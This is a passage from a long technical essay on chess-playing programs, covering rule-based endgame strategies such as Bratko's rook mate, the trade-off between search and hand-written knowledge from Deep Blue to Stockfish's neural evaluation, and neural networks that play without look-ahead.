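Garrido Merchán instead argues that a network that scores each move once, without playing out continuations, is unsuited to carrying out a plan, no matter how many rules it has or how exact they are. He found, for example, that giving more weight to checks made the rook network better at finding immediate mates but also made its games longer, and no choice of weight fixed both problems.

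His other evidence comes from full-size boards, where there are too many positions to store exceptions. The Connect Four network won at least 99.5 per cent of its games against random moves and the Othello network at least 86 per cent. Each network lost all 800 games against opponents that searched ahead.

No experiment in the paper matches the abstract's claim that a player with the same evaluation as the network, plus two plies of search, beats the network in every game. Such a test would have isolated the effect of look-ahead. The opponents on the full-size boards searched four plies in Connect Four and three in Othello, and each used its own evaluation, which shared no code with the network. Two-ply opponents appear only in the repetitions by other language models, also with separate evaluations, and the results vary. An Othello network by Grok 4.7 won 20 of 40 games against a two-ply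 opponent, and a second attempt by the same model lost all 40. Claude Opus 5's Othello network scored 50.8 per cent against another two-ply opponent.

The full-size networks also lacked rules that people could easily have given them. The Connect Four network had three tactical conditions and a preference for the centre column, but no rule about double threats. In a separate trial on a 4×4 board, the language model left out double threats because the calculation was too long to check by hand. That omission was a matter of convenience, so it doesn't show that the concept is hard to state.

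Later evidence in the same paper further weakens the case against the architecture. Claude Opus 5 built a second version of each endgame network that stored the distance to mate for every position. These versions had the same single-pass design and won from every position in the minimum number of moves. Garrido Merchán accepts that the limit is therefore what someone can derive for the network in compact form, rather than what the network can represent. Claude Opus 5's rules, which did not use the table of distances, forced mate against every defence from only 8.66 per cent of rook positions and 29.16 per cent of queen positions.

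So the remaining question is whether a short list of rules can win the rook ending at all.

### Seven rules that always mate

The computer scientist Ivan Bratko published such a strategy in 1978 with a proof on paper. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (Janičić, Marić and Maliković, 2018) proves by computer that a slightly modified version wins from all 175,168 positions, the same set on which the network was tested. This version never needs more than 33 moves.

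The strategy uses a few concepts that can be explained on a board. Capital letters are White's pieces:

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . k .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . R . . .
3  . . . K . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The rook on e4 confines the black king to a box three files wide and four ranks high, from f5 to h8. The "room" is width plus height, here 7. Moving the rook to e5 cuts it to 6. Before making such a move, White checks that the rook will stand between the two kings on a file or rank and will not be "exposed", meaning closer to the black king than to the white king. On e5 the rook is two king moves from each king, so if Black attacks it, White can defend it in time. With the white king on a1, the same rook move would be a mistake because White's king would be four moves away.

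White plays the first rule that applies:

| Rule | Move | Positions where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mate | Give checkmate | 1,512 |
| 2. Prepare mate | Make a move that allows mate next turn against any reply | 4,676 |
| 3. Squeeze | Shrink the box with the rook | 116,504 |
| 4. Approach | Bring the king towards the square next to the rook on the black king's side | 16,180 |
| 5. Keep the room | Make a king move that takes it no farther from the rook | 3,344 |
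| 6. Rook home | Put the rook beside its own king | 32,520 |
| 7. Rook safe | Send the rook to a distant edge | 432 |

Rules 3 to 7 have further conditions. Their moves must not give stalemate, moves under rules 3 to 5 must not leave the rook exposed, and a room of 3 or less restricts where the white king may go. Someone could still learn the whole method from a page of explanation.

The proof also shows why the method doesn't go round in circles, because it gives a measure of progress, which the queen network lacked. White needs rules 6 and 7 only in the first three moves. After that, as long as the room is above 3, every three moves either reduce the room or keep it the same while bringing the white king closer to its target square. Neither number can fall forever, so the room eventually reaches 3 or less, and White can then start the mate within a few moves.

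It also shows how strict the 6.99 per cent test was. Bratko's method still wins when a game lasts 33 moves from a position at most 16 moves from mate, even though some of its moves in such a game must bring the quickest mate no closer.

The rules don't require a different architecture. They form a ranked list, and each condition depends only on the current position and a candidate move. Janičić and colleagues had already translated the strategy into formulas made of "and", "or" and "not" so that a solver could check it, and Garrido Merchán builds his networks from those same operations. Only rule 2 requires looking past Black's reply, to White's following move, and it decides fewer than 3 per cent of positions. It is still a fixed test, which a network could include as one more condition. Garrido Merchán didn't try these rules, but it is fairly safe to predict that his method would work on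 them.

The fault more likely lies in the rules that the language model chose. They let the rook shrink the box only where it was safe from immediate capture, but the paper's account of them mentions no test of which king would reach the rook first, or whether the rook stood between the two kings. Bratko applied these tests to king moves as well as rook moves. A king that moves away can leave its rook undefended, which may be how the network lost so many rooks. Asking the model to check its arithmetic more carefully didn't help. In one comparison, a prompt with extra checking steps produced a rook network that made progress in 5.62 per cent of sampled positions, against 6.56 per cent without them.

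General rules also extend to other board sizes more easily than stored exceptions do. When Janičić and colleagues changed the size of the board, they found positions on 4×4 and 5×5 boards where none of the original rules gave a move. They loosened one condition and added an eighth rule, then proved the method correct for every square board from 4×4 up. The same eight rules therefore cover a 16×16 board, where a table would need an entry for each of the more than 14 million positions with White to move.

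A machine following readable rules won a restricted version of this ending long before there were computers. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built the electromechanical device and showed it in Paris in 1914. McShane (2022), in *El Ajedrecista*, reconstructs its likely method. If the black king came near the rook's side of the board, the machine moved the rook to the other side. Otherwise it brought the rook and then the king closer, one rank at a time. When the kings were two ranks apart, it gave check if they faced each other. If they did not, it counted the files between them, then made a waiting move with the rook if the number was odd or moved its king sideways if it was even.

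The machine never looked ahead, and in McShane's example its method takes 20 moves to mate from a position where mate was possible in 11. It also had an easier task than Bratko's rules. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, White always started with the king on a8 and the rook on b7, and Black's king could start anywhere except on the top two ranks. The wiki says that the machine always won in under 50 moves, though other accounts say it sometimes took longer.

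### Harder endings and the human window

The rook mate is easy for people, so it is an easy first test of whether expert knowledge can be written down. Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, trace pattern-based endgame programs back to Barbara Huberman's 1968 thesis. Huberman, who later won a Turing Award as Barbara Liskov, programmed three mates: with the rook, with two bishops, and with bishop and knight. She translated the advice in chess books into definitions of when one position is "better" or "worse" than another, and the program searched for a way to force a better position. Each better position was closer to mate, so she could prove that the program would reach mate from any starting position. Much of her thesis is about how hard the translation was, since the books left a lot for the reader to work out.

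Bratko and Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI research in Britain, turned this approach into "advice languages". In their language AL1, an expert states what to achieve and what to preserve along the way, such as "reduce the room without losing the rook". The computer then uses a small search to find moves that do both.

They also tried it on king and knight against king and rook, where the side with the knight is usually trying to draw. Bratko reports in *Implementing Search Heuristics Using the AL1 Advice-Taking System* that a program using fairly simple concepts performed about as well as a chess master. This ending is a harder test than the rook mate, but matching a master is a limited standard, because Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett found in 1980 that masters could not play it perfectly either. Later work also found errors in Bratko's original advice that he had not noticed and the comparison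 with a master had not revealed.

Ross Quinlan had a computer find the rules. He developed his decision-tree program ID3 partly on rook against knight, where the task was to decide whether the side with the knight would lose within a few plies. People supplied the features, and the program selected which ones to test and in what order. *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) describes a chess problem with 1.4 million positions and 49 yes/no features. Many positions had the same values for all 49 features, which left 715 distinct cases. A tree of about 150 nodes classified every case correctly. Trees built from a random fifth of the cases classified 84 per cent of the others correctly.

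The full tree was exact and each of its questions was readable, but Michie complained that chess experts could not make sense of such trees. The program chose each question for how efficiently it split the cases, so the order did not follow any reasoning a player would recognise.

People can use a program's method only if it requires no more memory and calculation than they can manage, a range Michie called the "human window". A tablebase for the rook ending needs no calculation, but nobody can memorise 175,168 answers. A program that searches all the way to mate needs little memory but far too much calculation. Bratko's seven rules stay within both limits, but the perfect Connect Four network probably doesn't, since a person would have to remember 751 separate positions.

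Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, tried to make decision trees understandable to people again with a method he called structured induction. An expert first divided the problem into smaller questions, each named in terms a chess player would understand. The computer then learned a small tree for each question and another tree to combine the answers. Shapiro used the method on positions where White has a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, and Black has a rook. His data, 3,196 cases described by 36 features, are still a standard test for machine learning. The trees classified every case correctly and were much easier to read than one large tree, but the expert had to supply the structure that made them readable.

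Later researchers tried to get more of that structure from tablebases. Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, divided endings into stages automatically and fitted a separate evaluation function to each. They wanted play that reached its goals as reliably as a human expert's, even if it took longer than necessary.

Mate with bishop and knight is a good test because strong players sometimes fail at it. In 2013 Anna Ushenina, then women's world champion, could not complete it within the fifty-move limit. Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Bratko derived a strategy for it in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010). Their program learned rules from tablebase positions and showed a chess expert the cases its rules got wrong. The expert explained what mattered in each position, and the program used the explanation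 to revise its rules. This partly overcomes the difficulty experts have in stating everything they know, because explaining one position is much easier than writing a complete theory of the ending.

The result was an ordered list of goals, with a short search to find the moves. Three chess teachers read the instructions and example games and judged them suitable for teaching. Their judgment is better evidence of readability than a count of rules or nodes, but they already knew the ending. A more direct test would give the instructions to players who could not yet win the ending and count how many then delivered mate.

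## What look-ahead adds to hand-written knowledge

Bratko's seven rules win the rook ending with almost no calculation. Nobody has written such a list for a whole game of chess, and until 2020 the programmers of most leading engines used look-ahead to compensate for the lack of one. Their engines became far stronger than any human player.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores positions in centipawns from White's side. The score right after White's move is in brackets, and the nine numbered scores are for the positions after Black's replies:

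```
A  quiet move     (+25)     1: +30     2: +50     3: +20
B  takes a pawn   (+120)    4: -200    5: +110    6: +140
C  pawn advance   (+40)     7: +60     8: +10     9: +80
```

A program that looks one ply ahead compares the scores in brackets and takes the pawn. A program that looks two plies ahead compares the worst outcome of each move, as in Shannon's diagram: +20 for A, −200 for B (reply 4 wins a knight) and +10 for C, so White plays A. This procedure is called minimax, and in a deeper tree it works back from the end, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

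Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer by scoring fewer positions. After the program has examined A, White is sure of +20. The program then examines B and finds −200 at reply 4. Black can now hold White to −200 or less whatever replies 5 and 6 are worth, so the program skips them. In C, reply 7 does not rule out the move, but reply 8 is worth less than +20, so the program skips reply 9. In total it scores six positions instead of nine. The saving depends on the order, and a program that examined B first, then C, then A would have to score all nine.

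Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, tried both methods on a position where White can give mate in one. Searching three plies deep, minimax visited 46,828 positions and alpha-beta 9,050. The saving grows quickly with depth. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that with *b* moves in every position, a depth of *d* plies and the best possible ordering, alpha-beta has to score only

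$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor} - 1$$

final positions. With 30 moves and six plies, that is 53,999 instead of 729 million. The same effort therefore reaches up to twice as deep.

Alpha-beta never changes the answer, but engines also use riskier shortcuts. In null-move pruning, as Klein describes it, the program lets one side move twice in a row. If that side still has no advantage, its first move was probably bad, and the program drops it. So engines use rules of thumb to choose which positions to examine as well as to score them. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of test results, shows how much these shortcuts leave out. Version 11 examined 2,734 positions to reach a nominal depth of six plies from the starting position, although there are about 119 million ways to play the first six plies. The depth is nominal because the engine cuts some lines short and extends others.

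### Why a crude evaluation can be enough

Klein's program evaluates positions using only the values of the pieces and one table of good and bad squares, which it applies to every type of piece. It gives White −55 in the mate-in-one position because Black has more pieces near the centre, but one ply of look-ahead corrects this.

The Greek gift is a more typical case. White gives up a bishop for the pawn on h7, beside Black's castled king, and follows with a knight check on g5. Beforehand, material is level and White has perhaps a little more space. A few moves later in Klein's example, every defence leaves Black mated or behind in material. A written rule for this sacrifice would need several conditions, such as whether Black can capture the knight on g5 and whether White's queen can join the attack. A program that evaluates positions only by counting pieces needs none of these conditions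 if it searches deep enough.

Many chess principles are forecasts that a program can check by looking ahead. An exposed king is a weakness because the opponent often wins material or gives mate later. If that happens within the program's search depth, counting pieces is enough to detect it. If no attack works, the search finds no loss, and the program correctly treats the position as an exception. A fixed penalty for an exposed king would apply in both cases.

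Even a little look-ahead can help. The chess network that overrode its own correct moves in Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles also estimates each side's chances in a position. In 97 per cent of those puzzles, it rated its own side's chances higher after the right move than after the move it chose. Trying both moves and comparing the estimates would have corrected nearly all of these errors.

Don Beal and Martin Smith tested an extreme case of crude evaluation in *Random Evaluations in Chess* (1994) by giving random scores to the positions where the search stopped. The program still played better than one choosing moves at random, and it improved as it searched deeper. This happens because the highest of many random numbers is usually greater than the highest of a few. For *n* numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average maximum is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.91 for 10 moves and 0.98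 for 40. The search therefore favours positions where the program has many moves and its opponent has few. This means it rewards mobility, the factor Slater tested in master games, although nobody programmed it to.

Search misses consequences beyond its last ply, and stopping at a fixed depth causes other errors. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named one of them the horizon effect. A program about to lose a bishop may give up a pawn, then another, because each sacrifice pushes the loss past the search's last ply. The program scores this as saving the bishop, but it loses the bishop anyway and is two pawns worse off. The usual partial remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth until no important captures are left. It prevents errors like the one in Shannon's queen exchange.

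Blocked positions are even harder, because fifty moves may pass without anything happening. In a 2008 online game that Klein describes, the engine Rybka was ahead in material against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, but the pawns were locked and it had no way to make progress. It avoided a draw by repetition because it evaluated its position as favourable, and it eventually lost.

### From Deep Blue to Stockfish 11

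Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, had 480 special-purpose chess chips. Its builders Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu report in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. In three minutes it could typically search every line to about 12 plies, and forcing lines much further.

Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 features. Some were as simple as a particular piece standing on a particular square, so the function held fewer than 8,000 principles. Others were quite subtle. One, which Klein takes from Hsu's memoir, gave credit to a rook on a file that was still closed but might open after an exchange.

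Speed alone had not been enough, as an earlier version of the machine lost a game in 1995 to Fritz, a program running on an ordinary computer, and Kasparov won the first match 4–2 in 1996. IBM then brought in the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to improve the machine's chess knowledge. The builders increased the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000, often adding them in response to a specific mistake in the 1996 match or in practice games with Benjamin. They also made the machine faster, so the two matches don't show how much the new knowledge contributed.

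Later programs needed much less computing power. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a PC and searching about 8 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2.

Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was the last numbered version to rely entirely on a hand-written evaluation. It has a rating of 3,481, plus or minus 19 points, in a November 2020 list from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a group of volunteer testers (Banks, 2020, *Stockfish 12 64-bit 4CPU Gauntlet for CCRL 40/15*). Stockfish 1.4, the oldest version listed, has 2,947. Stockfish therefore gained 534 points while people still chose the features and computers helped tune the weights. Version 11 is also first on the Swedish list, with 3,558 (Sandin, 2020, *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2020-07-11*).

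Neither number is on the same scale as human ratings, which have never reached 2,900. But the matches against Kasparov and Kramnik had already shown that features experts can state in words are enough for superhuman chess if a program can also calculate.

### What hand-writing costs

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers could measure unusually well how much weaker the program was with its hand-written evaluation than with a small neural network, because for a while it could use either. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a match of 60,000 games at ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move. The neural network version won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, scoring 63 per cent of the points, an advantage of 93 Elo. In a second match of 40,000 games, with more time and eight processor threads, the advantage was 89 Elo. The developers summed up the gain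 as more than 80 Elo.

The network achieved this while examining fewer positions. When the chess site Lichess switched to the new version, it found that 4 million positions with the hand-written evaluation took about as long as 2.25 million with the network, so the gap would have been wider if both had examined the same number of positions.

The 93-point difference is modest next to the gain from more thinking time. In older tests on Stockfish's data page, which don't name the version, eight times the thinking time added roughly 390 points in ten-second games, or about 130 per doubling. At that rate, the hand-written evaluation could have made up the difference with less than twice the time.

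The first network was trained to predict the score that the hand-written evaluation gave after some look-ahead. Part of its advantage may therefore have come from immediately estimating the score the old rules would give a few moves later, rather than from chess knowledge that the programmers lacked.

*DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2016) describes an earlier experiment that replaced the evaluation function of a different engine, Falcon, with a neural network that compares two positions and picks the better one. Falcon had come second in the 2008 World Computer Speed Chess Championship, and its programmers had spent nearly ten years on the original function, which had more than 100 parameters. The researchers trained the network on positions from games between chess engines, pairing a position from a game White won with one from a game White lost. They kept Falcon's search but adapted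 it to work with comparisons instead of scores.

DeepChess ran four times more slowly than the original Falcon but still scored 51.5–48.5 against it at equal time. This was the fairer test of the engines, but with a score that close, 100 games are too few to establish which was stronger. In another 100 games, DeepChess was given four times as much time and won 63.5–36.5, a difference of 96 Elo. That match compared the evaluations more fairly because the extra time offset DeepChess's slower speed, and the result is unlikely to be due to luck.

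In *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024) report a similar gain in Chinese chess, around 100 Elo, from replacing their engine's evaluation with a small network. But the old evaluation consisted only of piece-square tables, so the gain shows how much strength the engine lost by using a very simple evaluation, and it can't be compared with Stockfish's.

Later comparisons of Stockfish's two evaluations are harder to interpret because the developers stopped working on the hand-written one in 2020 while they kept improving the network. Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 points behind by the time they removed it in the summer of 2023. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a user tried the old evaluation inside Stockfish 16 and estimated that this combination was 30 to 40 points stronger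 in fast games than the last version without a network. If so, the improvement came from the search, since the evaluation had not changed.

*Remove classical evaluation*, the developers' note on a Stockfish code change, calls the engine's hand-written evaluation "probably the best of its class". The evaluation made up about a quarter of the program, but deleting it lowered the engine's rating by only about 2 points. Stockfish had kept it for lopsided positions only because it was faster than the neural network.

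### Does the gap close with more thinking time?

If calculation can replace knowledge, the network's advantage should shrink in longer games, and at first sight it does. In Stockfish's own tests with five-second games, version 12 led version 11 by 174 to 217 points, depending on the set of openings. With an hour per player, *FGRL rating list*, by the tester fastgm, puts the lead at 51 points. On the CCRL list it was 35, with a combined margin of error nearly as large. Version 12 also had other improvements, so not all of the gain came from the network.

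But longer games between strong engines also end in more draws, which reduce the rating differences. The smaller gap can be misleading, as two later versions of Stockfish, both with neural networks, show. Starting from ordinary openings, Stockfish 17 was 108 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 14 in ten-second games and 72 points stronger in one-minute games. Yet to match it, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much thinking time in the short games and sixteen times as much in the longer ones.

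### How strength grows with search

The classic measurement of what look-ahead adds to a hand-written evaluation comes from Ken Thompson, who around 1980 had versions of his chess machine Belle play each other at different fixed depths. Between roughly four and nine plies, each extra ply added a little over 200 rating points on average, with the later plies adding less. Diogo Ferreira ran a similar experiment in 2013 with the engine Houdini and found a gain of about 66 points per ply between depths 6 and 20. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a ply of Houdini's highly selective search covers far less than a ply of Belle's. Neither experiment tested depths of one or two plies, which would be closest to a player that relies on its principles alone.

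A recent neural engine provides a curve that starts with no search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network from scratch using only games it played against itself. Training took two and a half days on rented hardware and cost $43.20. Without search, the program plays the move to which the network assigns the highest probability. With search, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which has no fixed depth. The program repeatedly follows a promising line, adds a new position at the end, and uses the network's estimate of that position to update its evaluation of the moves leading there. Each repetition counts as one search.

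| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Search adds 1,593 rating points in all, and the first 100 searches account for 798 of them. The ratings come from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a set number of positions per move, and they depend on a third-party estimate of Stockfish's strength at each limit. At 100 searches, matches against Stockfish at two different limits gave ratings 128 points apart, which is a large error for most purposes but small compared with the 798-point gain.

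Stockfish 13's estimated rating rises from 1,700 at 1,000 positions per move to 2,470 at 10,000 and 3,100 at 100,000. So Braun's network without any search was roughly as strong as Stockfish examining 1,000 positions per move.

Both engines use neural evaluations, so neither curve shows how strong a hand-written evaluation would be without search. It would probably be weaker than Braun's network, which had learned which moves worked out well in earlier searches. Still, adding search to a network raised its rating by about 1,600 points, while replacing a good hand-written evaluation with a network, in engines that already searched, raised theirs by only 90 to 250.

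### Knowledge against brute force

Computer scientists argued for decades about how much a chess program should rely on look-ahead and how much on knowledge. Shannon doubted that examining every move to a fixed depth would produce good chess, and thought a program should pick out a few sensible moves as people do. Early programmers mostly followed him. Then in 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University rewrote their championship-winning program to examine every move, an approach known as brute force. The program kept winning, and most of their rivals eventually adopted the same approach.

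In the 1970s Donald Michie described a more general trade-off, in which a program can reach the same strength with much knowledge and little search or with little knowledge and much search. But he didn't regard the two as equally good, because a program that relied on huge calculations would fall outside his "human window", and he thought people needed to understand the machines they depended on.

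Berliner objected on the grounds of playing strength. In *Measuring the Performance Potential of Chess Programs* (1990), he and his colleagues compared versions of the chess machine Hitech that had different amounts of knowledge and searched to different depths. They found that once the programs searched deeply enough to avoid simple tactical errors, the version with more knowledge won nearly every game at equal depth, and searching a ply or so deeper could not make up for a large gap in knowledge. They predicted that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce world-championship chess in the foreseeable future.

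Berliner's prediction was about search without added knowledge, which nobody tried against Kasparov. Deep Blue's builders had increased both search and knowledge, so its victory seven years later did not refute the prediction.

In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (1997), Andreas Junghanns and Jonathan Schaeffer compared chess, checkers and Othello and argued that each additional ply of search improves play less than the one before. As computers get faster, programmers should therefore gain relatively more from adding knowledge.

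Knowledge takes time to compute, which leaves less time for search. Fruit, an open-source engine from the mid-2000s, had a fairly simple evaluation and beat many competitors with more elaborate ones. Klein attributes its success to the deeper search that the simple evaluation allowed. A new feature has to improve the program's judgement enough to make up for the lost depth. An expert's concept can be sound, readable and correctly programmed and still make an engine weaker, so its absence from a strong engine is poor evidence that it is wrong.

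Braun's experiments support Berliner's side in a setting Berliner could not have tested. Braun trained a network with about a thirteenth as many parameters as the full network to imitate what the main learning process had produced. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network reached a rating of 2,873, about the same as the full network with 1,000 searches. In another comparison, a different small network trailed its teacher by 176 points when each had 25 searches and by 258 when each had 250, so more search increased the better network's advantage over that range.

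### Whether anyone can understand the result

Stockfish 11 can reasonably be called understandable. Its evaluation consists of named terms, and a programmer can print the value of each one for any position. The engine also displays the line of play it expects. A player who prefers another move can enter it, see the reply, and continue until it is obvious why the engine rejected it. The player can repeat this for more moves than a coach would have the patience to explain.

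Readable terms also make a program easier to correct, if somebody knows what to change. Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder, once asked a strong player what was wrong with a positional move the program had made, hoping to turn the answer into code. The player's judgement turned out to be harder to explain than the program's move. Klein reports the reply as "Nah, you just don't play like that".

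The explanation can be complete when the sequence is forced. If White gives check at every move and Black has one or two legal replies each time, a person can go through the whole tree and confirm the mate, so the evaluation function hardly matters.

Quiet positions are different, because the line on the screen is only one path through the tree. In the small example above, the engine would show move A, reply 3 and a score of +20. It would not show reply 4, which explains why B is bad, or reply 8, which does the same for C. Someone checking the choice needs at least one good answer to every alternative, at every point where an alternative arises.

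Knuth and Moore's formula gives the smallest number of final positions that can establish the minimax score of a game tree with the same number of moves at every position. With 30 moves per position and a depth of 12 plies, that number is about 1.46 billion. A person checking one position a second without a break would need 46 years. Engines avoid much of this work by guessing which branches to ignore, but then an explanation of their moves has to include the reasons for those guesses.

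The margin can also be tiny. A scores 10 centipawns more than C, and each score is a sum of many terms for a position that may never occur in the game. Changing one mobility bonus could reverse the choice. Every term would still be readable, but a player couldn't use "the knight had one more square twelve plies later, in a line nobody played" as a reason in another game.

Stockfish 11 meets Lipton's least demanding standard, which is that each part makes sense. A person can follow its decisions in some positions but not others, and predicting its moves in general requires running the program.

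Kasparov's match against Deep Blue shows that an expert can badly misjudge such a program from its moves. Near the end of the first game in 1997, a bug caused the machine to make a strange rook move. According to Hsu, whose account Klein follows, Kasparov's team concluded that the machine must have calculated a mate twenty or more moves away. In the second game, Deep Blue made a quiet bishop move instead of going after a pawn, and Kasparov suspected that a person had intervened. Klein later gave the position to Rebel 8, a program from 1996, on a modern computer, and after a few hours it chose the same bishop move.

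Kasparov could see only Deep Blue's moves, but its builders had the code and the machine's records and could trace the bug. Even they could not have gone through all the positions behind an ordinary move, because a three-minute search at 126 million positions a second covered more than 22 billion.

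## Full chess without look-ahead: named tactics and neural networks

Without search, an engine like Stockfish 11 has to choose its move using only its chess knowledge. Researchers have tested two kinds of knowledge this way: a handful of tactics that any club player can name, and neural networks with up to hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers.

### Seven tactics as logic rules

Forks and pins are easier to turn into rules than "keep the king safe", because they have fairly exact definitions. Krishnan and Martens started from PAL, a program Morales designed to learn chess patterns from examples (*First-Order Induction of Patterns in Chess*, 1992). PAL altered an example position, a person said whether the result showed the pattern, and PAL adjusted its rule to fit. Krishnan and Martens adapted seven of the learned patterns so that each specified a move. For example, the pin rule applies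 when a bishop, rook or queen can move to a square from which it attacks an enemy piece in line with the enemy king.

They wrote the paper around 2022 and posted it in October 2026. In it they ran the rules on 325,830 positions from 5,000 Lichess games and computed two numbers for each rule. Coverage is the share of positions where the rule applies. Divergence is a measure of how much worse the rule's moves are than an engine's best move. A rule may propose up to three moves, and if it proposes three, its divergence in that position is

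$$e_1 + \frac{e_2}{\log_2 3} + \frac{e_3}{\log_2 4} \approx e_1 + 0.63\,e_2 + 0.5\,e_3$$

Here e₁ is the difference between the engine's score for its own best move and its score for the first proposal, and so on for the later proposals. The rule's overall divergence is the average over the positions it covers, so zero would mean every proposal was as good as the engine's choice. The scores came from Stockfish 14 and from Maia, a network trained to predict human moves, in this case those of players rated about 1,100. Neither could look more than one ply ahead.

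| Rule | What the move does | Coverage | Divergence (Stockfish) | Divergence (Maia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attacks an enemy piece | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Discovered threat | Uncovers another piece's attack | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Pin | Pins a piece to its king | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Check | Attacks the king | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | Attacks the king and another piece | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
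| Skewer | Gives check and exposes a piece behind the king | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
| Discovered check | Uncovers another piece's check | about 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
| Random legal move | | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

By Stockfish's scores, every tactic did worse than a random legal move. Taken at face value, this means a beginner would do better to choose legal moves at random than to fork the king whenever possible.

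### Was the random move really better?

A higher divergence than the random baseline probably doesn't mean that a tactic is worse than random play, because divergence adds up the errors of all the moves a tactic suggests, while the paper describes the baseline as a single random move. Suppose a tactic suggests three moves that lose 50, 100 and 300 centipawns. With weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, its divergence is 50 + 63 + 150 = 263. A single random move that loses 200 would score better, although a player who followed the tactic's first suggestion would lose only 50. The average random move loses 328 centipawns. Three suggestions that were each that bad would score 328 × 2.13 = 699, and every tactic except the skewer scores below that.

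The paper doesn't report how many moves each rule usually proposed. If the threat rule always proposed three, its average error per move was about 178, roughly half that of a random move. If it always proposed only one, the average error was 379. Three is more likely, since a rule that applies in 96 per cent of positions will often fit several moves at once.

The rules and the baseline were also tested on different positions, because each tactic is scored only in positions where it applies. This matters most for mates, which Krishnan and Martens gave an arbitrary large score, so missing one adds a huge error. Every position with a mate in one also allows a check, so the share of these positions in the check rule's average is more than twice their share in the baseline's. A fairer test would compare the rule's first proposal with one random move in the same position.

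So the table is poor evidence that forks are worse than random moves. It isn't evidence that the rules are good either, and the coverage column suggests a reason to doubt them. The fork rule applies in one position out of three, but forks that win something are surely rarer than that in ordinary games. The rule applies so often because it requires only that the move attack the king and another piece, even if the opponent can simply capture the forking piece.

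Krishnan and Martens concluded that their tactics resemble a beginner's play, because five of the seven had a lower divergence than the random move by Maia's scores. But a random move loses only 8 points on Maia's scores, compared with 328 on Stockfish's. Unless the units differ, Maia's scores at this depth barely change when a piece is lost, so they are a poor measure of how good a move is.

They also proposed a more direct test, a match between Maia and a version of Maia that follows the tactics. When several tactics applied, this version would follow the one with the lowest Stockfish divergence. Given the scores in the table, that would nearly always be the discovered threat, so the match would mostly test that one rule.

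In a follow-up, also posted in October 2026, Krishnan and colleagues had a program learn its own rules from 1,297 positions in beginners' online games, each paired with the move the beginner played. They also changed the measure to average over a rule's proposals instead of adding them up. On 100 further positions, the learned rules came closer to the beginners' moves than random moves did, as measured with Stockfish. The paper gives this result only as histograms. The test also measures how closely the rules match weak players, so a rule can pass by repeating their mistakes. Neither study had its rules play a game, so a player built from named tactics still has no rating.

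### Networks that play without a search tree

Networks that play without search do have ratings. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. Producing the 15.3 billion scores would take a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the score from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining any replies.

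The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Only about 1 per cent of the puzzle positions had occurred in training, so memorisation can't explain the result.

The researchers also trained a version that scores positions instead of moves. It chooses moves the way a program using Shannon's formula with one ply of look-ahead would. In a comparison of small networks, this version solved 77.5 per cent of puzzles and the move-scoring version solved 83.3 per cent. The researchers attributed most of the difference to the amount of training data, since each position supplies one position score but about 30 move scores.

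### One player, two ratings

In online blitz games on Lichess, which last a few minutes, the largest network reached a rating of 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. On a single scale, a gap that large would mean that the higher-rated player scores about 97 per cent against the lower-rated one, but here both ratings belong to the same network. A separate tournament among engines also gave 2,299, but this does not confirm the lower rating, because the researchers used that rating to set the tournament's scale.

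Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. First, people usually resign lost positions while programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing won games. Its training data scored every forced mate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so it could switch between winning plans without completing any. Second, people and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two groups' rating scales may have diverged. Third, a national master found occasional tactical mistakes in the network's games, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

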